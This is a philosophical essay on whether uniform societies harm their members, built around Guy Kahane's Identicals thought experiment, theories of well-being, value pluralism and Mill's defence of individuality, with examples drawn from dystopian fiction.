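# Enforced sameness: whether uniform societies are bad for the people in them, and what follows for pluralism

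## What enforced sameness is, and whom it could harm

Enforced sameness is likeness among people that a state, a community or a technology brings about by punishing, preventing or engineering away difference. Most readers know it from dystopian fiction, but critics have also accused totalitarian states and some traditional communities of it. The philosophical question is whether anyone has lost anything if a government makes everyone in a society alike and everyone is content.

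People have not always assumed that uniform societies are bad for the people in them. In *Individuality as Difference* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane recalls that in early modern Europe, people could be accused of "singularity", the vice of wanting to differ from others, for even a small departure from custom. Under Polish communism, the poet Wisława Szymborska repeatedly heard that bliss lay in merging with the "nameless masses". Today we are usually told to respect difference, but Kahane points out that someone can think it wrong to mock people for being different and also think that a world without differences would be perfectly fine.

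### Uniformity, conformity and coercion

Uniformity means that people are alike in character, beliefs or way of life, whatever the cause. Conformity means adjusting oneself to what others do or expect. Coercion is force or the threat of it. The three tend to occur together, and Kahane complains that John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* is the classic defence of individuality, often conflated uniformity with conformity and the lack of freedom.

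Sameness, conformity and coercion can each occur without the other two. People with the same genes and surroundings might grow up alike without anyone forcing or imitating anyone, and Kahane builds his main thought experiment, the Identicals, on that possibility. A dancer in a synchronised troupe conforms, and so does a guest who reads the Haggadah aloud with the rest of the table at Passover. They mean to match the others, but nobody compels them, and the guests go home as different from one another as they were when they arrived. Kahane also notes that a totalitarian regime could try to enforce extravagant difference. It might, for instance, order every citizen to wear a different costume. Those citizens would still be doing what the regime expects of them, so a dissident who refuses and goes to prison is a clearer case of coercion alone, because she neither conforms nor becomes more like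 her neighbours.

The Hutterites, a Christian group who live in communal farming colonies, enforce strict conformity, but Kahane cites an observer who saw women altering their clothes little by little in the hope that nobody would notice. Even there, enforcement had not produced full uniformity. The distinction between sameness and its enforcement matters because a person who objects to a uniform society may be objecting to the force used to maintain it. To judge whether sameness itself is bad for people, one has to imagine it without that force, or at least with less of it.

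### Four invented societies

Novelists and screenwriters have imagined enforced sameness in progressively milder forms. In Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, written in 1920 and 1921, the citizens of the OneState have numbers for names, march in step and live in glass apartments watched by the secret police. Many rebel, and the state responds with executions and compulsory brain surgery that removes the imagination.

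In Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970), a central computer assigns people their jobs, homes and spouses. Monthly drug treatments keep them docile, and a long breeding programme has merged all races into one "Family". Most members are satisfied and do not know that the system kills them at about 62.

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), technicians grow people in bottles for one of five castes and teach them in their sleep to prefer their own caste, so the World State rarely needs open force. Nearly everyone is happy, and people take a drug called soma when they feel bad. The rulers send misfits to live on islands with other misfits.

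Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus*, which began in November 2025, starts with a virus that joins all but 13 people into one peaceful and permanently happy mind. More than 886 million people die in the process. Afterwards, the joined refuse all violence and cater to the immune, but they still intend to absorb them.

*Pluribus* differs from the novels because the infected share one consciousness and one another's memories, so it is unclear whether they are still billions of similar people or one person with billions of bodies. If they are one person, what happened to everyone else seems closer to death than to uniformity. A viewer's horror at the hive is therefore weak evidence about whether sameness is bad for people who remain separate.

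In *Should we be afraid of consensus?*, an Ethics Centre essay on the series, Earp (2025) suggests that enforced happiness might harm even those who actively want it, because happiness worth having comes from hardship, from setting and reaching goals, and from caring for others. This is an objection to empty contentment, so it would not apply to a society of hard-working, kind and courageous people, however alike they were.

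### Dystopias that people want

In *The precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, Ord (2020) names the "unrecoverable dystopia" as one way for humanity to lose its potential, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. Civilisation survives in such a world, "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". By definition, this state is practically impossible to reverse, unlike a tyranny that may fall in thirty years.

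Ord sorts these dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives examples on its dystopia topic page.

- Nobody wants the society that the writer Scott Alexander imagined, in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates it, and no citizen can safely be the first to stop.
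- Some people want the world of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and impose it on the rest. North Korea is arguably a real example on a local scale.
- Most might want, or say they want, a future that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described, in which uploaded minds or AI agents take over all activity and turn out not to be conscious. The civilisation is busy and ingenious, and there is nobody in it whose life can go well or badly.

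A critic of Orwell's world can point to people who would leave if they could. Where most people want the world they have, the critic has to name something they lack but do not miss. This is fairly easy in Bostrom's example, because the beings in it have no experiences, and on most theories nothing can be good for such a being. The critic can't use that argument against a contented uniform society, because its members are conscious and enjoy their lives.

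Judging whether a uniform society is bad for its members requires a moral theory, and theories disagree about what such a society lacks. According to the EA Forum page, a classical utilitarian might call a world dystopian even if everyone in it permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because far more happiness was attainable. Few of the inhabitants would agree. It is also hard to know how much weight to give people's approval of their society when the society has shaped that approval. Huxley's Epsilons, for example, are glad to be Epsilons because technicians conditioned them to be. Philosophers call a desire that has shrunk or changed to fit a person's options an adaptive preference.

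### Bad for whom

A personal good makes a life better for the person who lives it. Impersonal value makes a world better even if it makes nobody in it better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the difference with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Instrumental value is the value something has only because of what it leads to, like the value of money.

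Suppose a state allows its weavers only one pattern. A weaver may have a worse life because her work is the same as everybody else's, in which case she has lost a personal good. There may also be an impersonal loss, if a world with one pattern is worse than a world with hundreds even when no weaver or buyer is worse off. Or perhaps nobody will now discover a warmer cloth, in which case variety had instrumental value. The decree could cause all three losses at once, and an objector who does not say which one she means is hard to answer.

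William MacAskill defends an impersonal position in *The Saturation View*. He holds, roughly, that each further life that nearly duplicates existing ones adds less to the value of the world, even when it goes very well for the person living it. Welfarists, who think that well-being is the only value, cannot accept an impersonal loss of this sort. To object to sameness, they have to show that it makes somebody's life worse, now or later. That person might be a dissenter, a contented conformist or a grandchild who inherits a society that has stopped learning. Some philosophers also ask whether a group can have well-being of its own. If it can, whole peoples and cultures could be harmed too.

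Asking whether a uniform society is bad for the people in it assumes that "bad for" means something more than "bad". G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for" makes no sense as a separate idea. When I say that pleasure is good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my getting it is good. If Moore was right, we can't separately ask who loses from sameness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he assumed what he needed to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every value judgement we want to make. Thomas Hurka revived the challenge in 2021, so the question remains open, though most work on well-being assumes Moore was wrong.

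### What makes a life go well

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

A hedonist holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. By that measure most citizens of *Brave New World* do very well, and sameness could harm them only by boring them or making them miserable. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you the experiences you most valued, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life without your actually doing any of those things. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake. If he was right, something matters to a life besides how it feels. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they care about real activities for their own sake, so the intuition against the machine is useful even if it is false. That reply is better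 than its reputation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the example.

Desire theorists say that a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants. Derek Parfit showed that they cannot simply add up satisfied desires. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. If satisfied desires were simply added up, starting the drug would make the addict better off. A state could likewise claim to make its citizens better off by creating desires in them in order to satisfy them.

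One repair to the desire theory gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. But these desires can be uninformed. An orphan trained as a monk from the earliest age might choose to stay in the monastery when offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, because he has no conception of what those lives would be like. Some desire theorists therefore look to what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts.

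We can use a genuine desire theory to criticize a uniform society by its members' own standards, but only if they actually have desires that the society leaves unsatisfied. Suppose a contented member of one of Huxley's castes would want an unusual life if she knew about such lives, but does not want one now. Giving her one would satisfy none of her desires. Anyone who still calls it a benefit has in effect adopted an objective list theory.

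An objective list theorist holds that some things besides pleasure and satisfied desire, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people in their own right. On one version, which goes back to Aristotle, these things are good for people because they perfect human nature. Autonomy, which means running one's life by one's own informed choices, is often proposed for the list. Kahane wants to add individuality, which means being different from others in ways that matter.

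This kind of theory can most easily explain how people who are happy and have what they want could still be losing something. But it can seem condescending, since the theorist claims to know what is good for people who neither want it nor would enjoy it. A hybrid theory avoids this by counting an item as good for someone only if they also enjoy it or want it, but then someone who would get neither pleasure nor satisfaction from being different loses nothing by being the same.

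None of these theories implies what a government should do. A person can believe that sameness is bad for contented people and still oppose any interference with how they live. On some readings, Mill held a similar view.

### Social pluralism and value pluralism

Opponents of enforced sameness often call for pluralism, a word with several meanings. Yumatle (2015), in *Pluralism*, describes it as an interpretation of social diversity that can be cultural, political or philosophical. Social pluralism is the coexistence of different ways of life and outlooks, or the aim of preserving them. Value pluralism is the claim in moral philosophy that there are several basic values and that they do not reduce to one. Its opponents, the monists, include utilitarians who think friendship and knowledge matter only as far as they add to happiness.

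The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes an argument for value pluralism based on regret. People can reasonably regret giving up an option even when they chose correctly, which would be odd if that option had offered only less of the same thing. The entry also distinguishes value pluralism from relativism, since a value pluralist need not think all value systems are equally true.

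Some political theorists, following hints in Isaiah Berlin, have tried to derive social pluralism from value pluralism. William Galston argues that there are many goods and no common scale for ranking them, so the state should let people live as they choose unless they harm others in certain ways. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* rejects this inference. *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism* raises the related difficulty that someone who takes the plurality of values seriously seems bound to accept that at least some states organised around illiberal values are legitimate.

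The objection is a good one, because a ruler might believe that piety, courage and learning are each good in their own right, draw up one timetable that combines them, and impose it on every subject. He would be a value pluralist ruling a uniform society. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, rightly calls the existence of very different but equally permissible moralities within one society a "possible" implication of moral pluralism.

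Wanting a diverse society doesn't imply believing in more than one basic good, either. A hedonist recognises only one, yet she may want a society full of different ways of life because different people enjoy different things. *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism* observes that many citizens of diverse countries are monists themselves. They believe that there is one best way to live, but they live among people who disagree about which way that is.

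Social pluralism can also exist only between groups. Kahane remarks that cultural diversity offers little individuality when each cultural group is strictly uniform. A country of a dozen strict sects would be diverse as a whole, but a child born into one of them would still grow up among people who dressed, worked and believed alike.

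## The view that sameness is bad for each person

Kahane thinks a child who grows up perfectly happy in a strict sect could still be missing something, because she is so much like everybody around her. He holds that being different from other people is good for the person who is different, apart from any advantages it brings. If he is right, a uniform society can be bad for its members even if nobody forced them to be alike and none of them minds.

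### The Identicals

Kahane starts from an old illustration for *Brave New World* that shows rows of identical clones. He asks the reader to suppose that the clones also have the same personalities, hobbies and pasts, and are all thinking the same thought right now. Most people would find this chilling. A pulp story would also include a brutal regime that enforces the sameness and crushes a rebel.

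Kahane imagines a uniform society without a regime that enforces the uniformity. Purely natural causes happened to produce a population whose members match in every quality. Nobody engineered them, and none of them is a copy of an earlier original. He calls them Identicals because "clones" would suggest a laboratory. He expects this society to remain disturbing, and if it does, coercion cannot be the whole explanation.

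Perhaps the Identicals are not free, since it seems unlikely that free people would act in unison year after year. Compatibilists, who think an act can be free even if earlier causes determined it, can accept that free people would do this, because people with the same starting point and the same surroundings will make the same choices. Libertarians about free will think earlier causes leave a free choice open. On their view the choices could still all coincide, as a thousand fair coins could all land heads, but nobody would expect it.

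The Identicals can be autonomous too. Each makes her own informed choices, follows her own idea of a good life, and could live differently if she wanted to, but she always chooses what the others choose. Kahane also describes the reverse case, in which a committee of creative geniuses runs somebody's life. That person's life might be thrillingly unlike any other, but she would have no autonomy.

The Identicals are not inauthentic either, since they imitate nobody and act on their own deepest inclinations. Because they all share the same nature, an Identical who made herself different might be the inauthentic one. Kahane adds that inauthenticity is a failure within a person, whereas the trouble with an Identical must depend on what the people around her are like.

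### Whether duplicates count for less

Another explanation is that an Identical seems to matter less than one of us. Nozick once proposed that a being must be a "unique, individualized I", with its own slant on the world, to be morally important. He dropped the uniqueness requirement because he could imagine science-fiction duplicates who shared even that slant but would still be genuine selves.

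Shelly Kagan makes a similar connection to explain why humans have a higher moral status than other animals. He argues that an animal's preferences are generic to its species, while a person sets her own ends, which differ at least somewhat from other people's. Kahane replies that choosing one's ends is separate from being different from others, since the Identicals choose theirs. If difference conferred moral status, the Identicals would rank below most animals, which vary more than they do, and this is very hard to believe. It would be just as wrong to throw an Identical in front of a runaway trolley to save five people as to throw one of us. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt agreed that people's moral value would not fall "in the slightest" if they were all exactly the same.

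It is hard to find a moral fault in the scenario. Nobody did anything wrong to bring it about, and the Identicals are perfectly equal, so an egalitarian should welcome it.

The unease might instead be about being replaceable. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, a mother prepares a robot to take the place of her sick daughter if the girl dies, and the father fears that science has shown there was never anything unique about her. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, wrote that differences of character "give substance to the idea that individuals are not inter-substitutable". His view seems to imply that someone could exchange a lover for an exact duplicate and lose nothing. Frankfurt disagreed. He imagined meeting a young woman exactly like one of his daughters. He would be bewildered, but he would not decide that he had been wrong to love his daughter or accept the other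 woman as a substitute, because he loved his daughter as a particular person and not as a set of qualities.

Kahane largely sides with Frankfurt and explains the father's refusal by the history he shares with his daughter but not with the newcomer. Identicals also share a history with the people they love. If someone switched your partner for another Identical during the night, you wouldn't notice, but the woman beside you in the morning would not be the woman you love. Kahane also replies that nobody in the scenario is replacing anybody, which I find more convincing. The Identicals' lives would still look bleak if they were all hermits.

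### Rarity and variety

Nozick also wondered whether duplicate selves might be less valuable because they are less scarce. Kahane answers that being rare is different from being an individual. The last human on Earth would be extremely rare, but she would have nobody to differ from. Even one exact double would threaten a person's individuality, though she would still be rare.

Philosophers of technology have begun to discuss scarcity in a more practical setting. In *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, Nyholm (2024) returns to a question he had raised with John Danaher about whether language models that sound like a particular person affect that person's value as a unique individual and as a scarce resource. Danaher and Nyholm had suggested that a duplicate might let someone do more good by making her less scarce. In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Mann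 and colleagues (2024) ask how duplicates would affect the value of relationships. Their subject is close to Kahane's, but being scarce is different from being distinct, since a surgeon could be irreplaceably scarce in her town and still resemble every other surgeon in the country.

The remaining candidate is variety itself. Defenders of diversity mostly say that it is useful, for instance because people who live differently discover better ways to live. But Kahane stipulates that the Identicals already live wonderful lives and understand the world well, so they have little to gain from such experiments. Leibniz held something like the impersonal view, that the more diverse a world is, the better. Kahane doubts that we ought to make the Identicals differ from one another if this would be worse for them. He also gives a case in which the world's variety and one person's good change by very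 different amounts.

Suppose that one Identical out of thousands becomes markedly different. The world is barely more diverse than before, but Kahane says the change is "momentous" for her. A population of 1,000 Identicals contains 499,500 pairs of people, and the two people in each pair are exactly alike. When one person changes, only 999 of those pairs, or 0.2 per cent, come to differ, but she now differs from everyone else. If the Identicals troubled us only because their world is dull, her change should seem a very small improvement.

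The example is persuasive, but it changes both the woman's own life and how much she differs from the others. I picture her doing something new, such as leaving the others to study birds, and a reader may be glad for her because her days have become more interesting. To isolate difference, we should keep her life the same and change everybody else's. If the other 999 take up ornithology while she goes on exactly as before, she has as much individuality as in the original case, so on Kahane's view she has gained as much from it. But it is much less obvious that anything momentous has happened to her.

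This does not refute him, because some things people care about do depend on what others did. Explorers have cared very much about being first to reach a pole, even though the journey is the same if a rival has already been there. But the woman who carries on as before need not want anything like that.

### What the theories of well-being leave out

On the standard theories of well-being, the Identicals live very well. They spend their days pleasantly and do not feel depressed about being alike, so a hedonist would find nothing wrong with their lives. They also have everything they want, and everything they would want if they were fully informed and reasoned well. If they deeply wanted to be different, a desire theorist could count that as a frustrated desire. Kahane thinks they should want to be different, but he sees no reason why they must actually have that desire.

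Objective list theories do no better, since the Identicals can have deep knowledge, impressive achievements and a fine appreciation of art. Friendship is the one difficult item. Williams suggested that friendship involves the thought that one's friend is different from oneself, and it is hard to see how two identical people could give each other much. Kahane therefore allows for two kinds of Identical, where each person of one kind pairs off with a person of the other and all the couples do the same things in parallel. He finds this only very slightly less horrifying than a world with one kind.

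He concludes that the theories are incomplete, because they imply that these lives are close to perfect and he is sure that they are not. He sees uniformity as the only remaining explanation, so he argues that individuality belongs on the list of objective goods. In support, he says that we would find it "instantly intelligible" if the Identicals tried to differentiate themselves, even if they had to sacrifice something to do so.

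We would, but we would be imagining people who had come to want to be different. A desire theorist can already explain why being different would be worth some sacrifice to them. Kahane needs the case of an Identical who has no such wish, and it is less clear that she has a reason to give up anything. Like any argument by elimination, his also assumes that he has listed every possible source of the unease.

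He draws only a modest conclusion from the thought experiment, though. Many people already yearn to stand out, and some make real sacrifices for it. He uses the Identicals to show that such people need not be shallow, confused, or secretly after freedom or attention. The difficulty about desires is less of a problem for this conclusion than for the claim that every Identical is badly off.

### What an Identical goes without

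If individuality is a good, we should be able to say something about what it does for a person. Kahane begins with how relationships start. Philosophers distinguish choosing, where a person has a reason to prefer one option, from picking, where the options are equivalent and she just takes one, like a tin from a supermarket shelf. Someone who looks back on meeting her closest friend may see it as one of the great turning points of her life. In a crowd of Identicals, she could only have picked a friend. She might grow attached to the person she picked and refuse to exchange him, but it would not have mattered whether she picked him or his neighbour.

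Williams imagined people "printed off" from a prototype. He thought that someone who loved one of these copies would feel surer of what she loved as the copies grew apart. The alternative would be to love the type they all belong to, which would be like loving a work of art in some reproducible medium. Kahane adds that one can still grow attached to a single copy, as he has to his collapsing copy of Dostoevsky's *The Double*. He might refuse to swap it for a new one, but he is fond of it as a copy of the novel, which is what he really values. He then asks what it would be like if others could value you only in that way, with nothing at stake in their dealing with you rather than with another copy. He believes that such a person could not value herself or what she does in the ordinary way either.

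Choice cannot fully explain why attachments matter. Parents do not choose their children from a range of candidates, and few people choose their brothers, yet these attachments are among the most important anyone has. Kahane can reply that parents come to cherish what is distinctive in the child they have. Still, a bond can matter a great deal even if it did not begin with a momentous choice.

Kahane's other examples concern a person's relation to her own life. Referring to people by numbers is dehumanising, but he thinks it would be appropriate to call the Identicals David1, David2 and David3, because they differ only in being separate people. An Identical could take pride in having faced hardship bravely, but he could not sensibly boast, like Sinatra, that he did it his way, since everyone else did it that way too. He would lack what Kahane calls "pride in distinction", the pride of having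 done something unique or of having done it in a unique way.

People also want their existence to make a difference. The Identicals could each make a large difference if, for example, the planet's survival depended on every one of them operating a machine correctly, but they would all be making the same difference. Unlike the Identicals, people who differ from one another can each bring something into the world that exists nowhere else, even if they have no wider effect.

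Kahane acknowledges that these examples will work only on readers who are already "at least half-sympathetic". A baker who takes pride in a good loaf, and does not care how many other bakers make the same one, will probably not recognise the loss he describes, and I doubt she is mistaken.

### Which differences count

Mill's critics accused him of celebrating mere eccentricity. Kahane quotes one of the earliest, Leslie Stephen, who objected that "though goodness is various, variety is not in itself good". This is a serious objection to calling difference a good, because most differences are worthless. The Identicals would be no better off if each had unique fingerprints or a different number of hairs.

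Kahane accepts Stephen's point and builds it into his theory. He holds that a difference benefits the person who has it only if it bears on something already valuable, which makes individuality a second-order value that can add to other values but cannot create value where there was none. The Norwegian novelist Karl Ove Knausgaard, for example, wrote that the ambition to write something exceptional had kept him going all his adult life. On Kahane's account, a novelist who writes an exceptional book gains twice, once from writing something good and again because its goodness is unlike that of other books. A novel that was merely bizarre would bring neither benefit.

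Kahane also applies this to evil. The Zodiac Killer, who murdered people and sent bizarre ciphers, was one of a kind. Kahane says his originality need not have made his life go better, because a distinctive way of doing something of negative value has only negative value to build on. A person who fails grotesquely at something everybody else finds easy also gains nothing from being the exception.

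Most of us are not exceptional in Knausgaard's sense, but personality can distinguish people too. One person is blunt and expansive and another is sceptical and stubborn, and these traits seem neither good nor bad. Kahane suggests that every person is valuable and that her personality is her own way of realising that value. He even gives some credit to Roland Barthes's list of his likes, which included cinnamon, marzipan and the smell of new-cut hay, because together they form a sensibility. By this standard, nearly every difference of temperament counts, including those between two people who wear the same clothes and say the same prayers.

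The standard also depends on a prior view about what is valuable. A sect's elder might accept all of Kahane's theory and add that only piety is valuable, so the colony needs to leave room only for different forms of piety. Kahane acknowledges that people who seem to disagree about individuality may instead disagree about value. To criticise the colony, he would have to argue that the elder has left out other goods and show that the colony suppresses differences in them.

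Rivalry is a more awkward problem, because if standing out is good for me, I may have reason to hope that other people become duller. Kahane accepts that some differences create winners and losers. Comparing a masterful pianist with someone who cannot play at all adds to the pianist's individuality but not to the other person's. But he considers having *more* of some value a thin sort of difference, and he rates having it in a different *form* more highly. The contrast between two novelists with different styles makes both more distinct, and neither has to be better than the other.

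He also says that wishing for other people's decline would be vicious, since becoming more alike would be bad for them, and that we would gain little if the wish came true. An athlete who wins because the others stumble has a poorer victory, and there is little distinction in being the only righteous man in Sodom. These replies work well for achievements, whose worth depends partly on the quality of the competition, but less well for temperament. A witty person stands out more when her town turns solemn, so on this theory she benefits from her neighbours' loss, even if it would be wicked to hope for it.

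### Being distinct and standing out

Our reaction to the Identicals can support only the claim that it is bad to be indistinct. Kahane also believes that it is good for people who are already distinct to stand out further. He argues for this separately, because a person can be distinct without being remarkable. Suppose you could achieve either something unique or something harder and more complex that many others have already done. He thinks we often have a reason to choose the unique achievement simply because it would set us apart. Many people would agree, but some of them may be valuing novelty for other people's sake, because they think a new achievement gives the world something that a repeated one does not.

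Kahane says he will have achieved his main aim if readers accept only that it is bad to be indistinct. This claim also matters most for judging uniform societies, because it could apply to everyone in them, not just to a few frustrated geniuses.

Kahane sketches a way to measure individuality: compare a person with everyone else, counting only the differences that bear on value, and add up the scores. If d(i, j) is the score for person i when she is compared with person j, her individuality is the sum of d(i, j) over everyone else. A function f then converts that total into a benefit to her. Kahane prefers a curve that rises steeply at first and flattens later, so that the earliest differences benefit a person most. The French poet Paul Valéry wrote of "the evil of not being unique", and Kahane takes the phrase literally by letting the curve start below zero. Comparison with an exact double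 then gives a negative score, and a person benefits from her individuality only after she passes a threshold of distinctness.

The curve determines how much a person should give up to be different. Below the threshold, being different is worth giving up a lot, but well above it, difference matters little more than as a tie-breaker between otherwise equally good options. Oddly, someone can also become more individual, up to a point, by becoming more like a few people who are themselves very unlike the majority, as a villager might by taking up the habits of the only two poets in the district.

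### From the Identicals to real societies

No real society is anything like the Identicals. Kahane nevertheless thinks that our unease largely remains when we consider the "mere" grey uniformity of some totalitarian and traditional societies, though he grants that other factors are at work there. He carefully removed those factors from the case of the Identicals. A reader who pities the citizens of a grey dictatorship may be pitying them for their fear or poverty, and we cannot tell from the argument from the Identicals how much of the pity is for their sameness.

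The people in these societies also differ a good deal. Two farmers in a village with fixed customs have different marriages, griefs, jokes and tempers, and many such differences count by Kahane's own standard. Kahane himself warns against exaggerating the uniformity of rural life. In the early 1300s, an inquisitor who doubted the orthodoxy of the people of Montaillou, a village in what is now southern France, interrogated them. He could not seriously have questioned their individuality.

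The curve makes it even harder to draw conclusions about the villagers from the Identicals. If the first differences between people do the most good, the villagers already have most of the benefit, and the further differences found among modern city-dwellers would add less. The villagers could be badly off only if the threshold of distinctness were quite high. Kahane does not say where it lies, and he is not entirely sure that everyone in a modern society is above it.

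Oscar Wilde quipped that "most people are other people", and Knausgaard wrote that we are "as good as identical". Kahane replies that from far enough away even Wilde is a minor variation on the flamboyant type, so we have to look closely at people to learn how different they are. He thinks that seeing most human beings as barely distinguishable is a failure of attention, and compares it to the remark that all Asians look alike. This is a good reply to Wilde, but it also counts against calling a traditional society drably uniform, since the people who do so are often outsiders who see the matching clothes and don't know anyone there.

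Another objection is that this concern is modern and Western. A few centuries ago, most people lived in communities with fixed roles, where success often meant repeating what their predecessors had done. If sameness is bad for each person, they would all seem to have been unfortunate. Kahane accepts that widespread preoccupation with individuality is extremely recent, but he points out that the same is true of concern with autonomy, equality and even personal happiness. We readily say that very many past lives seriously lacked autonomy. He thinks we should say that many also lacked individuality, even if they were good in other respects.

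He also shows that the wish is old. In the "Complaints of Khakheperraseneb", an Egyptian text from roughly 2055 to 1650 BC, a writer laments that his ancestors have already said everything and longs for "unknown utterances" free from repetition. Around the year 1000, the Japanese court writer Sei Shōnagon filled her *Pillow Book* with idiosyncratic lists, knowing that she praised things other people condemned. These examples show that modern Westerners did not invent the desire. But both writers wanted to be original, so we can learn little from them about a ploughman who had no such wish. Kahane's argument requires that the ploughman was missing something too.

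Kahane's case is stronger when someone punishes difference. He says that when a Hutterite elder scolds a woman for ironing her skirt in a distinctive way, the elder disrespects her autonomy and also suppresses her individuality. Those could be two separate wrongs, because the woman has an interest in controlling her own clothes and perhaps another in not looking exactly like her sisters. She evidently cared about the skirt, so we can count the second interest without deciding whether someone content to conform has it too.

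### Where the horror comes from

If readers' aversion to sameness comes from many stories about oppression, it may well persist for a while after Kahane stipulates that nobody in his story is oppressed. Almost every picture most of us have seen of identical people in rows involved an oppressive regime, including the illustration he begins with. He evidently feels this influence himself, since he gives up the word "clones" to avoid "irrelevant associations".

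Something other than tyranny could also explain why the Identicals disturb us. They all have the same thought at once, which can suggest a hive like the one in *Pluribus*, even though Kahane insists that they are separate people. He also offers a milder case in which you discover that you have one complete double. This case helps him because such doubles are disquieting in fiction even without a regime in the background. But fictional doubles so often try to steal somebody's life that the unease may be about theft rather than sameness.

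One way to test the feeling that sameness is bad for each person is to describe a life from the point of view of the person living it. A woman gets up early, walks by a river with a friend she loves, and spends the afternoon on a proof that has defeated her for months. She solves it and goes to bed happy. Then the reader learns that thousands of other women, none of whom she has copied, had the same day. Some readers will feel sorry for her. Others will feel something more like vertigo, which is not a judgement that her life has gone badly.

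I think this objection only weakens the intuition. If people still pity her after hearing the story from her point of view, their pity is some evidence for Kahane's view, and better evidence than a shudder at the rows of clones.

### A loss that nobody feels

Kahane says that an Identical's misfortune does not depend on anyone noticing it, so it makes no difference that the woman by the river will never miss what she lacks. She would be no better off if she falsely believed she was unique. He compares her to a Sisyphus with amnesia, who is still condemned to push the same rock even though he has forgotten every earlier trip up the hill.

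The idea that a loss can harm someone who never feels it is not absurd. Many people think that a man is worse off if his wife and friends secretly despise him, even if he never finds out. A desire theorist can explain this harm, because the man wants their affection and does not have it. A contented Identical, however, does not want to be different. Her case is closer to that of someone brought up without knowledge who does not want any. Objective list theorists consider that person badly off.

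The two still differ, because the ignorant person lacks something in her own mind that teaching could supply, while whether the Identical suffers the evil depends entirely on what other people are like. Suppose we spread the Identicals out, one to a planet, with no means of ever learning about each other. If the comparison includes everyone who exists, each of them is exactly as badly off as she was in the crowd, which is hard to accept. If it includes only the people around her, the evil disappears, because there is no one left to resemble. Kahane considers limiting the comparison to a person's social surroundings, but says he does not know how to draw the boundary without being arbitrary. He notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a similar problem about whom to compare.

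An objective list theorist can accept that difficulty and add individuality to the list. Hedonists will not add it, and neither will anyone who thinks a good must matter to the person who has it. They can still agree with Kahane about people who mind sameness, such as Szymborska among the "nameless masses", or the colony women who altered their clothes a little at a time. Sameness frustrates something people like these want for themselves, and even a community that never punished anyone could leave them worse off by giving them no way to be different.

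## The view that the harm lies in lost freedom

On this view, enforced sameness harms people because others impose it on them, and the likeness that results is only a sign of the harm. When an elder scolds a woman for the way she irons her skirt, a defender of freedom can object that the decision was hers to make, whether or not looking different would be good for her. A state that makes everyone live alike has to decide much more than dress, including where people work, whom they marry and what they believe. Defenders of the view have to say what a person loses when others decide these things for her, and whether she still loses it if she is happy with the result.

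### Mill on choosing a plan of life

Mill, in *On Liberty*, accepts that customs are evidence of what earlier people learned, and that adults should teach them to the young. He gives three reasons why a grown person should still not simply follow them. The people who formed the custom may have had too narrow an experience, or misread it. The custom may suit most people but not her. And even if the custom is good and suits her, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of her distinctively human abilities.

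The first two reasons would no longer apply if planners had found an excellent way of life and raised people to suit it, but the third would. Mill argues that people exercise perception, judgement, discriminating feeling and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these faculties weaken without use, as muscles do. Someone who chooses her own plan of life has to observe her situation, reason about where each course would lead, gather what she needs for the decision, discriminate between the options, and then keep to her decision with firmness and self-control. If she lets her neighbours choose for her, she needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation.

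Mill admits that others might guide such a person along a good path and keep her out of trouble. But he asks what her "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and he thinks replacing even the stunted people of his own day with them would be a considerable loss.

The example helps to show that we care about more than what gets done. It does not show that undeveloped people are badly off, because "worth as a human being" sounds like a measure of how good an example of a human being someone is, and even a very good example can have a wretched life. Mill tries to connect development to well-being by saying that a person who develops becomes more valuable to himself and has a fuller life. Someone who thinks, with Aristotle, that perfecting our nature is good for us will agree, but a hedonist will ask whether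 the fuller life is also more enjoyable. Mill, who was a utilitarian, evidently thought so, since he also calls individuality one of the main ingredients of happiness.

If Mill is right, people who conform contentedly may lose more than those who rebel. Mill says that restraining people in matters that affect nobody else develops nothing valuable in them, except the force of character they may develop by resisting. If they give in, the restraint "dulls and blunts the whole nature".

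But Mill goes too far when he says that anyone who acts from custom makes no choice. A Hutterite colony may decide a carpenter's clothes, prayers and trade, but he still has to judge timber, calm a quarrel between apprentices and decide what to say to a dying friend. These tasks use most of the faculties Mill lists. Mill also concedes that it is better to follow custom intelligently than blindly. A woman who compares her community's way of life with others and decides to keep it has done everything he asks, even if she lives exactly as her grandmother did.

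### Whether Mill valued difference itself

The chapter gives some grounds for Kahane's complaint that Mill ran difference together with freedom. In much of it, though, difference is a by-product. Mill says that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it is not the best in itself. He adds that people need different lives because they are already different. He compares lives to boots, which fit only if they are made to measure or chosen from a large stock, and says people's minds vary at least as much as their feet. If people were all alike, this argument would allow them all to live the same way.

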